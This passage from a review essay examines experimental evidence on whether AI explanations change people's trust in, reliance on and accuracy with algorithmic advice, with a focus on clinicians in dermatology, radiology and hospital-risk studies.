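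Even if people with more trust reliably followed more advice, that would not show that raising a person's trust makes her follow more. A trusting doctor may follow a program more often than a wary colleague because she is less sure of her own judgement, and an explanation won't change how sure she is. When researchers have compared groups with and without explanations, trust and reliance have often not changed together, as in the hotel-review experiment and the bread shop.

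### Following wrong advice

In the car experiment, Matschak and colleagues altered some of the input data so that the program was right only half the time. This let them count helpful changes of mind (from a wrong answer to right advice) separately from harmful ones (from a right answer to wrong advice). Over twelve cars, the average participant made 0.6 helpful changes and 1.0 harmful ones. Trust correlated at 0.17 with helpful changes and 0.26 with harmful ones. Participants who trusted the program more were therefore at least as ready to switch to its wrong advice as to its right advice.

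Matschak and colleagues then used a path analysis, which splits the link between two measurements into separate routes. They wanted to know how people's sense that the program was transparent was related to harmful changes. The results, which read much like correlations, came out as follows:

- Among people with the same level of trust, who held the program equally responsible for the result, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes (−0.255).
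- People who found it more transparent also trusted it more (0.796), and trust went with more harmful changes (0.265). This route contributes 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211.
- They also held the program more responsible for the result (0.664), which again went with more harmful changes (0.327). This route contributes 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217.

The sum is −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173, so on balance people who found the program more transparent made more harmful changes. They also made more helpful changes, by almost the same amount (0.174).

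The negative route makes sense if understanding the program's reasons helps people catch errors. The other two suggest that this benefit could disappear because a program that seems open about its reasons also seems competent, and people find it easier to shift responsibility onto it. The evidence for this account is fragile. Only the charts were randomised. People rated transparency, trust and responsibility themselves after finishing the task, and the three ratings overlap too much for a statistical model to separate them cleanly. Without any adjustment, perceived transparency had a small positive correlation with harmful changes (0.14), so the protective route appears only in the adjusted model.

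The randomized comparison shows smaller differences. Judging by the published correlations, participants who saw the charts made about 0.3 more harmful changes each than those who didn't, and about 0.1 more helpful ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Professionals may also differ from these participants in how responsible they are for their decisions. A doctor who must answer for a diagnosis can't blame a program as easily as someone guessing a car's price on a website.

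### Results instead of reasons

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback (telling people how each case turned out). In two experiments, 1,511 online participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that most affected the algorithm's estimates, either for that couple or across all couples. About half of the participants learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on a second date.

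Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how much weight people gave the advice, so their results concern reliance. Feedback increased that weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four comparisons was clearly distinguishable from chance. Ahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that explanations had no robust effect on trust, but all four estimates were positive, so a small increase is more likely than none. Nothing in these experiments suggests that seeing the factors made people reject the advice.

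Ahn and colleagues point out that feedback increased people's reliance on the algorithm much more than it increased their accuracy. The algorithm was more accurate than the average participant, and seeing only its estimates cut people's errors by 14.6%. Adding a chart brought the reduction to 15.8% or 17.0%, but the extra improvement could be due to chance. Feedback without a chart brought it to 18.5%, but the benefit of feedback was statistically clear in only one of the two experiments.

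This may be partly because of how people reacted to single cases. In an exploratory analysis, people who received feedback generally gave the algorithm more weight over time. But when following it had just made their prediction worse, they gave it less weight in the next couple of predictions. One bad result is poor evidence against an algorithm that usually predicts better than they do, and relying on it less tended to make their next prediction worse too.

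The participants were lay people predicting dates, and the experiments predate current AI models. Still, outcome feedback shows experts how often the algorithm is right, which is the evidence the Danish psychologists asked for. Retailers soon get this feedback from their sales figures, but a doctor estimating a patient's cancer risk may wait years for it, whereas explanations are available much sooner.

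### How much accuracy improves

Haag gives the best overall estimate of how explanations affect accuracy, based on 33 studies in which people chose between right and wrong answers. The comparison of explained recommendations with no help covers about 4,600 people, and the comparison with unexplained recommendations covers about 7,700. The table gives the differences in accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

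| Comparison | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained recommendations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained recommendations, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small. A randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen one who saw only the recommendations about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. If test scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, adding explanations to recommendations would raise the average by less than one point, while explained recommendations would raise it by about five points compared with no help.

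Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example by checking whether it assigned people to groups properly and whether it dropped too many of them afterwards. The average gain was 0.28 in the studies at high risk of bias, more than five times the gain in those at low risk. The result for the low-risk studies alone is compatible with no benefit.

Most of the participants were not professionals. They judged, for example, whether mushrooms were edible, whether online comments were abusive and whether borrowers would repay a loan. One exception is a neurology study by Gombolay and colleagues, which tested a medical group as well as members of the public. According to Haag, explanations did not consistently improve accuracy in that study, and people who found the system more explainable tended to make worse decisions. Haag also excluded tasks with a numerical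 answer, such as how much stock to order, and experiments in which the same people worked with several forms of help, as in Chanda and colleagues' test of their melanoma system.

Professionals elsewhere have gained from almost nothing, like the neurosurgeons with heat maps, to quite a lot, like the factory workers. An average across lay tasks can't predict which of these a new system will resemble, but it does mean that a designer who expects a large gain from explanations should have a specific reason.

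### Feelings, following and accuracy

The claim that explanations build trust is better supported for people's feelings than for their behaviour. People who see a system as explainable usually say they trust it more, and clinicians who receive explanations sometimes do too, though the rise is small in experiments and far from universal. It is still plausible that explanations make people more likely to follow advice, since the speed-dating participants, the radiologists with heat maps and the prescribers all became somewhat more willing to accept it. Greater trust or reliance does not show that decisions improve.

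Neither review found that explanations usually lower trust, so the rival view doesn't hold as a general claim about how people feel. It could still hold for whether people follow recommendations in particular situations, such as the bread shop. The reviews by Atf and Lewis and by Rosenbacke and colleagues don't contradict this, because they mostly summarise what people say about their trust. Haag's studies concern right-or-wrong answers, so they don't cover a planner who quietly replaces the recommended order with her own either.

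If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, they should make people's decisions more accurate, but on average they improve accuracy very little. Haag's data offer only limited support for the possibility that this small average combines large gains where people can check the reasons with losses where they can't. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average gain was still only 0.10, and the remaining studies differed from one another little more than chance would predict. Large gains like those of the factory workers, or of the people who answered law-school questions, therefore look like exceptions.

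## Does expertise change the effect?

Most of the evidence on average effects comes from lay people, and professionals may react differently. A popular idea is that the same explanation persuades novices but prompts experts to object. A novice who reads that a mole has irregular borders and uneven colour has little basis for objecting, while a dermatologist may disagree with part of that description.

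The popular idea that explanations raise novices' trust but lower experts' is easy to confuse with a simpler one, that experts follow less advice than novices whether or not it comes with reasons. Suppose that without explanations, novices follow 60% of a program's recommendations and experts follow 40%. If explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points, experts still rely on the program less, but explanations affect both groups in the same way. If explanations raise the novices' figure to 70% and lower the experts' to 30%, the popular idea is right. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to compare people of differing expertise with and without explanations, and few have run such a study.

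### Skin diseases and written reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports the largest comparison. In 2024, the researchers showed 12 photographs of skin to each of 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. The lay people decided whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians and students had the much harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses without a list of options. The program's diagnosis was right for ten of the 12 images that each lay person saw, and for an average of 9.5 of the 12 in the harder task.

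Participants saw the diagnosis and a confidence score, either alone (the prediction-only condition) or with one of three explanations: a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images and that newer models have since surpassed. The researchers' own program made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V then listed features of the image that supported it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. The written explanations therefore couldn't reflect how the program reached its answer. But this design kept the advice the same while varying the explanation, which the eye-tumour study did not do.

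The table shows how many percentage points each form of help added to participants' unaided accuracy. For physicians, it counts only the diagnosis they put first.

| What participants saw | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, all images | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
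| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Written explanations helped lay people most when the program was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The gap between the gain and the loss was significantly wider with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.032), although neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant by itself. So the reasons seem to have made lay people follow the program more without helping them judge when to follow it. (These are the same participants whose losses DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports, so the result counts only once.)

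Lay people still did best overall with written explanations, because the program was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations added 4.8 points when the program was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other programs, written explanations would help lay people on balance whenever the program was right more than about 58% of the time.

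Physicians showed the opposite pattern, gaining most from the prediction alone and least from written explanations. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages. But the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and written explanations could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with written explanations being anywhere from 21 points worse to 4 points better.

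One result does favour written explanations for physicians. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.494) than when they had no AI (0.084). This could matter in practice, because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can send the patient to a specialist. Judging by its significance level, though, the higher correlation is based on fewer than thirty physicians.

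### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient to the program's errors. When the program was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by at most about two points, whichever form of help they had. Lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6 to 21.1 points.

But the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong diagnoses from the program, and if those images were of average difficulty, copying every wrong answer would have lowered accuracy on them by only about 11.5 percentage points. When a physician would have been wrong anyway, switching to the program's wrong diagnosis is also over-reliance, but it doesn't change her accuracy.

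The physicians also often passed over the program's correct advice. The program was right about 80% of the time, yet with its help they put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases. Even if all of those answers came from the program, they ranked its correct diagnosis first only about four times in ten. They were more willing to include it lower on their list of three diagnoses. The list contained the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases with the program's help, up from 16.1% without it. Part of their apparent resistance to the program's errors may therefore have been a general reluctance to put its answer first.

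Clinicians who start with higher accuracy seem less resilient. The hospital clinicians in the University of Michigan's trial were slightly more accurate unaided than the lay people who judged moles (69.7%), but biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about ten percentage points. The lay people lost more, so training may well give some protection, but the two tasks are too different to show how much.

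The lay people's task also made wrong advice more damaging, because it had only two possible answers, and anyone who began to doubt the right one could only switch to the program's wrong one. Physicians could choose from 445 diseases, so a physician who doubted her first diagnosis could enter a disease the program hadn't suggested. A fairer test of resistance to wrong advice would use diseases that physicians recognise about half the time and count how often they give up a right diagnosis for a wrong one.

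Primary care physicians are not dermatologists, and their unaided scores suggest they were far from expert at this task. Specialists may find explanations more useful. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were slightly more accurate on average with explanations than without them. Of these, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. Unlike GPT-4V's explanations, these named the features the system had actually used, so the difference in results may be due as much to the explanations as to the doctors' expertise.

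### Medical students, and seeing the AI first

The medical students did the same task as the physicians, which removes one of these problems. Xu and colleagues report that students relied more on the program than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also classed participants as deferential if they gave no right answers on the images that the program got wrong. After adjustment for age, knowledge of skin disease and other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points higher among people who knew less about skin disease than among those who knew more.

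The term "deferential" is misleading when the task is this hard. A physician who ignores the program and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance (0.885^2.5) of getting all 2.5 of the relevant images wrong, so she would probably be labeled deferential without having deferred. A lay person who ignored the program would have only a 9% chance of being labeled that way.

Weaker students would also earn it more often than physicians, even if they followed the program no more. A student who was right 8.4% of the time would have an 80% chance of getting all of those images wrong. A skill gap of about three percentage points could therefore produce the whole difference between the two groups. The adjustment for knowledge of skin disease should remove some of this problem, but it used only two broad categories. Students also relied more on the program even when it was right, which is harder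 to explain by skill, so they probably did defer more, though by an uncertain amount.

In the study's detailed results, people with ten to twenty years of medical experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but people with more than twenty years did not differ detectably from those near the start of their careers. These results only partly support Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's university department, which describes resistance to wrong advice as increasing directly with clinical experience.

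The researchers also had some participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, in the group given written explanations.

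The 19-point rise amounts to roughly four people, because the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, and the label has the weakness already described. The rise would be concerning if it held up, because a doctor who opens a scan at work may find the AI's answer already on the screen. However, seeing the AI's answer first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Lay people who saw it first were 0.5 points more accurate by the end, and physicians who saw it first were 2.0 points less accurate, but both differences are well within chance.

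Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes little effort, but Spillner and colleagues' student drop-out task shows that it can backfire.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compares more closely matched groups, because both were doctors doing the same task. One group was 106 radiologists. The other was 117 specialists in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them. Every doctor saw some X-rays with arrows pointing to the problem and some without arrows. The table shows the effect of adding the arrows.

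| | Internal and emergency physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Rating of the advice's quality (1 to 7) | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 7) | 0.10 or less either way | 0.10 or less either way |

The gains in accuracy and quality ratings were statistically significant for the internal and emergency physicians but not for the radiologists. That doesn't show that explanations help non-specialists more than specialists, which would require a significant difference between the two groups' gains. The arrows added only 2.3 points more for the non-specialists than for the radiologists. The published significance levels imply that, if the arrows helped both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

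The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labeled as coming from an AI, they were right 94.6% of the time. In the same condition, the internal and emergency physicians scored 86.8%, almost as high as radiologists who had no arrows and thought the advice came from a human colleague (88.0%). On the hardest case, where scores were much lower, the arrows appear to have helped radiologists substantially too. Radiologists may also have needed the arrows less, because a trained reader could already tell from the written findings where to look.

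Gaube and colleagues did not ask the doctors directly how much they trusted the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues count the experiment as finding no effect on trust, which fits the unchanged confidence ratings better than the non-specialists' higher opinion of the advice. This experiment used only correct advice, but an earlier one by the same team, with the same X-rays, included wrong advice that doctors often failed to reject. Radiologists in the earlier experiment rated advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but participants followed advice to the same degree whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI. Expertise may therefore affect how doctors rate an AI's advice more than whether they follow it.

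### Less trust, but more need for reasons

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) report an online experiment in which people with more expertise in the task trusted an AI-based decision-support system less. They conclude that the focus on explanations may be overrated for novices but that explanations are vital for experts.

This is nearly the opposite of the idea that explanations persuade novices and provoke experts. If novices are ready to take the advice anyway, explanations can add little, whereas an expert may hold back until she sees reasons. The argument is plausible, and it fits what physicians told Teach and Shortliffe in 1981, that a computer consultant must explain itself. But experts' lower trust shows only that they are harder to convince, not that explanations will convince them. Chanda and colleagues provide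 somewhat better evidence that explanations raise experts' trust, because clinicians diagnosing melanomas gave the same system slightly higher trust ratings when it explained itself.

A 2006 study by Arnold, Clark and colleagues had similar results with insolvency practitioners, who handle the affairs of companies that can't pay their debts. Programs that gave recommendations still ran on hand-written rules then. According to Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, the novices were much more likely to follow the program's recommendations because they lacked knowledge of the field, while the experts first wanted a strong argument in the field's own terms. If the program advised closing a company, a trace of the rules it applied might satisfy a novice, but an expert might want to hear that the company's main customer is about to leave and that no bank will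 lend against what remains. Ye and Johnson's auditors also responded most to explanations that justified a conclusion.

On this evidence, a poor explanation might not sway an expert when a good one would, so it is risky to generalize about experts from one kind of explanation, such as GPT-4V's short lists of visible features.

### Real skill and self-rated skill

Experienced professionals tend to be both skilled and confident, so a study of them rarely shows which of the two makes them resist advice. Schaffer and colleagues separated skill from confidence with a game. Each of their 529 online players split a restaurant bill with two simulated companions for about 170 rounds, ordering either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster each time. Lobster earned more points in the short run, but the companions tended to copy the player's last order, so repeatedly ordering it could leave everyone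 worse off. An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated how the companions would respond and recommended a dish. Some players also saw a bar chart of the points each dish would probably earn.

Before the game, players rated their familiarity with games of this kind. After a training session, they took an eleven-question test of how well they understood the game. Players who claimed more familiarity tended to do worse on the test (correlation −0.30) and made slightly fewer good choices in the game, while those with higher test scores made slightly more. Claimed familiarity was therefore a poor guide to skill, and Schaffer and colleagues treat it as a measure of overconfidence.

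The two measures also related differently to following advice. Players who claimed more familiarity followed the adviser less, despite saying they trusted it more. Test scores had no direct link to following advice once the analysis allowed for other factors, but players with higher scores followed it slightly more because they kept better track of the game. Refusing the advice was usually a mistake. The most error-prone version of the adviser recommended the best dish in 60% of rounds and the error-free version in 78%, while players chose the best dish in 59%.

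The bar charts had no general effect on how often players followed the advice. Among the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity, the charts raised the rate from about 30% to about 40%. They made no detectable difference among the other three quarters, including the players who claimed the most familiarity.

Among the most confident quarter of players, those who saw the charts were worse at reporting what was going on in the game. Schaffer and colleagues call this automation bias but also suggest information overload, which seems a better description because these players didn't follow the advice any more often.

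The measure of overconfidence may pick up players who agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which could distort the result for trust. Few people have studied games about splitting restaurant bills, so a high familiarity rating may come from such a player. She would also agree that she trusted the adviser, and she might do badly on the test because she was paying little attention. The researchers removed players who gave the same answer to every question, but milder cases could remain. They also don't report separately how the charts affected whether players with high and low test scores followed the advice. That comparison matters most for professionals, because a radiologist who rates her own skill highly, for example, usually has good reason to.

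### Checking, overconfidence and room to improve

Researchers have offered different reasons for the way experts react. Xu and colleagues think it is because experts can check the AI's answer. Xu told Zewe that clinicians form their own diagnosis and then use their training to judge the AI's. Lay people have little to check the answer against, so a fluent explanation may become their main reason for believing it.

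The physicians' low scores fit this account poorly, because the diagnosis they had in mind was wrong almost nine times in ten. They could still have been checking the explanations, since a doctor who would never have thought of Lyme disease may notice that a description of a ring-shaped rash doesn't match the photograph. But if they were checking well, the written reasons should have helped them recognise right diagnoses. Physicians with written explanations gained about ten points less than those who saw only the prediction on images that the program got right, and did about three points better on images that it got wrong. Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, the written reasons put physicians off good advice more than they protected them from bad advice, as overconfident troubleshooting would.

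The evidence that explanations help experts check recommendations is stronger where the expertise is more specific to the task. The Siemens workers who compared circuit boards with a faultless one caught almost all of the program's errors when they had heat maps. Spitzer and colleagues allowed for differences between general and specialised radiologists and still concluded that step-by-step reasons help.

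Another explanation is that experts are overconfident. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and argue that experts reject good advice mainly because they believe in their own competence. They cite a study in which experienced radiologists tended to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more easily. Overconfidence could also explain why the experienced forecasters in *Algorithm Appreciation* discounted an algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

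Overconfidence explains why experts might follow less advice in general, but it does less to show how explanations affect them. Overconfident experts might dismiss the explanations along with the advice, which would leave their reliance on the advice unchanged. Schaffer and colleagues' self-assured players seem to have done this. Explanations would reduce reliance only if experts argued with the reasons given.

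Wolczynski and colleagues' own experiment suggests that effort also matters. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI that was always appropriate, and were never told whether they or the AI had been right. Among people who rated their financial expertise highly, acceptance of the advice declined as the decisions went on. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgment. They didn't test explanations or require the self-rated experts to have any qualifications. But a written explanation gives a busy professional more to read and reconcile, so it might wear out her patience even if she agrees with it.

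The simplest account is that experts have less to gain. An explanation can do little to improve the accuracy of a radiologist who is already right more than nine times in ten, which probably accounts for much of what Gaube and colleagues found. Lay people's results in the skin experiment are consistent with this. Participants whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential started with lower accuracy and improved by 9.3 points with the program, compared with 3.8 for the rest. However, those gains reflect the advice as a whole, not just the explanations, and people with the lowest scores tend to do better on a second try anyway.

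The primary care physicians had more room to improve than any other group of doctors described here, because their accuracy started at 11.5% and the program assisting them was right about 80% of the time. But they gained no more from written explanations than from the prediction alone, and perhaps less, so having less to gain can't explain their result.

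## Which features of an explanation raise or lower trust

The primary care physicians who gained so little from written reasons might have reacted differently to an explanation that was shorter, of another kind, or in agreement with what they already thought. Researchers have studied each of these possibilities, and whether experts read explanations at all. But nobody can yet say which matters most, because none of the main studies compares all of these features and, apart from one experiment with students, each has between 14 and 39 participants.

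### How much explanation

A doctor who sees more of a program's reasoning can check more of it, but also has more to read and dispute. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested the effect of the amount of explanation on 28 clinicians involved in diagnosing breast cancer, 17 of them radiologists. The clinicians classed breast images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten at a time, first without help and then with four versions of a program that was 81% accurate overall. The first version gave only an answer. The second added a probability for each of the three answers, the third also marked the tumour's location, and the fourth also showed where the program was more and less confident about that location.

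| What the program showed | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Agreement with the program (1 to 5) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.03 | 3.22 | 3.18 | 73.6% |
| Plus probabilities | 2.98 | 3.17 | 2.89 | 74.1% |
| Plus location | 3.09 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 66.3% |
| Plus confidence about location | 2.89 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 66.8% |

Trust hardly changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant, although the drop with the fullest explanation came close (p = 0.073). Accuracy fell by a statistically significant seven percentage points or so once the program marked the tumour's location. Compared with seeing the answer alone, clinicians given the fullest explanation agreed with the program a little less, found it harder to understand and took about 55% longer over each image.

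Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the plain answer was the best of the four designs. They may be right, but every clinician saw the versions in the same order, so tiredness could have lowered the later scores. The seven-point drop in accuracy is also less than one image in ten, and a slightly harder series of images could have had the same effect. Accuracy fell when the location marks appeared and then stayed about the same as the explanations grew, so the marks themselves may have misled people.

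The best evidence that a moderate amount of explanation works better than a little or a lot comes from students. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an experiment in an online course where an algorithm adjusted the grades students gave one another. It involved 103 students, according to WARC, a marketing research company. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they read an explanation of how the grading worked. Their trust fell again when they also received further information about their own result. Kizilcec found no such differences among students whose grades matched their expectations.

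A disappointed student may accept a procedure that sounds fair, then find something to dispute in the details of her own grade. This is nearly the reverse of the bread shop, where learning the method seems to have made people less willing to take the advice. Perhaps this is because a shopkeeper who knows the method can try to improve on it, whereas a student can't award herself a grade. A doctor is more like the shopkeeper, because she makes the final decision. The experiment had only about 34 students at each level of explanation, and not all of them were disappointed.

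The right amount of explanation probably also varies from person to person. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, an exploratory study of a system that detects emotions, Springer and Whittaker (2018) found that the same transparency made some people think the system was more accurate and others less. The flat average for trust among the breast-cancer clinicians could hide similarly opposite reactions.

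### What kind of explanation

Different kinds of explanation answer different questions, and an expert may well prefer whichever kind answers the question she has at the time. If a program warns that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care, a list of influential factors might have rapid breathing at the top. A counterfactual explanation might describe how much slower the patient's breathing and heartbeat would have to be for the warning to disappear. A rule would state which readings were enough to trigger the warning.

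Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 hospital nurses and physicians explanations in the form of lists of factors, counterfactuals and rules. The explanations concerned five fictional patients, based on real records, whom a neural network had flagged as high-risk. After each explanation, participants rated their agreement that it had increased their trust in the prediction, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Lists of factors scored 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30, and the lists' lead was statistically significant.

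Participants also ranked the five factors they thought most important for each patient, and could change the ranking after each explanation. On average they moved 0.81 factors after a list, 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. These changes measure an effect on what clinicians think, whereas the trust ratings record their opinions about an effect. The lists may have changed rankings more partly because they contained more factors, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.8 in the other two kinds of explanation.

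When participants rated each kind of explanation overall at the end, lists still scored highest for trust, but the difference could have been due to chance. Brown and colleagues had no group that saw the warnings without explanations. An expert had also confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the study did not test whether lists would make a nurse more likely to believe a false alarm. The order of preference may not hold elsewhere, since prescribers in the chemotherapy study found counterfactuals easier to understand than ordinary local explanations. The clearest preference was for brevity, as 30 of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important factors rather than the full list.

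An explanation can also either describe a problem or suggest a solution. *Describe or Direct?* (O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 20 final-year medical imaging students in New Zealand, who had to repair staff rosters that broke a department's rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that Anthropic has since replaced, wrote the explanations. For some problems it only described what was wrong, and for others it suggested changes, such as (to invent an example) moving a particular radiographer to the night shift.

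The students trusted the directing explanations more, with a median score of 3.62 compared with 3.36. They also generated fewer directing explanations per problem, a median of 1.43 compared with 2.00. They solved problems faster and made fewer failed attempts, but those differences could be due to chance. But a directing explanation includes a new recommendation, so the students may have valued the suggested solution more than the reasons. The trust score also averaged in ratings of efficiency and of how much students liked the tool, which would favour anything that saved them work.

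In discussion groups afterwards, students said that wrong suggestions had lowered their trust and that one of the several solutions offered was usually wrong. One student's trust rose after they stopped following the suggestions exactly and used them only to see which part of the roster needed attention. Roster software shows within minutes whether a suggestion works, so bad advice does less harm in rostering than in medicine. The students had spent about 43 weeks on clinical placements but were novices at rostering. Experienced managers might resent being told what to do.

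Explanation and accuracy both affect trust, and *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied both in one study. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 cases of lung disease, choosing from three possible diagnoses with help from a conversational AI. The AI's explanations were presented as highlighted text, a decision tree, a flowchart or a table. In half of the cases, the doctors used a version of the AI that made wrong suggestions more often.

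| | Stated trust (1 to 5) | Doctors' accuracy | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 96.4% | 92 |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 97.3% | 93 |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 95.5% | 106 |
| Table | 3.02 | 96.8% | 88 |
| More reliable AI | 4.66 | 97.5% | 88 |
| Less reliable AI | 2.72 | 95.5% | 102 |

The AI's reliability changed trust by 1.94 points, while the most and least trusted explanation formats differed by 1.15 points. Chu and colleagues found no sign that any format had the dangerous effect of keeping trust up when the AI made more mistakes. Format also had no detectable effect on doctors' accuracy, but they were right so often that there was little room for one.

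Chu and colleagues had expected doctors to trust decision trees most and highlighted text least. Some of the eight doctors who liked highlighted text best said they knew it from other chatbots and that it kept the whole case in view, so familiarity may explain much of its high score. Doctors used tables fastest and trusted them least. Decision trees took 79 seconds per case with the more reliable AI and 107 with the less reliable one, a much bigger increase than for tables or highlighted text. Doctors may have used the branches to check doubtful advice, but if so, the extra checking did not measurably improve accuracy.

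The form of the advice can matter a great deal in a single experiment, as it did for the radiologists who saw lists of five diagnoses. But apart from a few outliers, the results Haag pooled varied so little that no kind of explanation is likely to be far better for accuracy than the others.

### Whether the explanation agrees with the expert

A program's explanation may determine how a doctor treats a patient when the recommendation differs from her own judgment, but when the recommendation matches it, she will usually do the same thing whatever she thinks of the explanation.

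The hypothetical hospital program from earlier shows how large the difference can be. The program is right 80% of the time, and the doctor finds its reasons unsound in 10% of cases when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own, there are only two possible diagnoses, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. The table gives the probability that the program is right.

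| | Before she reads the reasons | Reasons seem sound | Reasons seem unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program agrees with her | 90% | 93% | 70% |
| Program disagrees with her | 63% | 72% | 30% |

A program's explanation changes a doctor's decision only when the two disagree on the diagnosis. In that case, she should follow the program if its reasons seem sound and keep her own diagnosis if they don't. When they agree, unsound reasons should make her less confident, but the shared diagnosis is still the better choice.

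Disagreeing with the program probably also makes an expert judge its reasons more harshly, because she already has a diagnosis in mind and notices any evidence for it that the program has left out. Suppose that when they disagree, she finds fault with the program's reasons in 30% of the cases where it is right, instead of 10%. The program is then right in 56% of the disagreements where its reasons seem unsound to her, so she would do better to follow it anyway. An explanation is therefore most useful when the expert and the program disagree, which is also when she is most likely to find fault with it unfairly.

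Kizilcec's result fits this account, since explanations affected only the students whose grades contradicted their expectations. Among the breast-cancer clinicians, agreement with a suggestion correlated with trust in it at 0.85. The clinicians gave both ratings on the same screen, which probably inflated the correlation, but it again suggests that experts mostly trust advice they already agree with.

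Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. Participants tried a mock-up that showed the risk of treatment failing to control the virus in three hypothetical patients, along with the factors behind each estimate. Wu and colleagues report that participants wanted reasons mainly when the program's estimate differed from their own. This is plausible, but the interview evidence they give for it comes from one participant, who expected to open the explanation after a disagreement and probably not otherwise. They did not measure when participants would open explanations in their daily work.

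Other participants wanted reasons even when they accepted the estimate, because they needed to know what to do about it. One said they would deal with transport first if the lack of it accounted for half of a patient's risk. This is a sensible way to choose what to ask a patient about, but the factors show what the program's estimate depends on, which may not be what makes treatment fail. Arranging transport might therefore reduce the real risk by much less than half.

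Participants also said that homelessness, money problems and lack of family support often stop patients from taking their medicine. If the explanation for a low-risk rating lists only laboratory results, a clinician who knows that the patient has just lost his home has good reason to doubt the estimate, as did the planner whose store was about to close.

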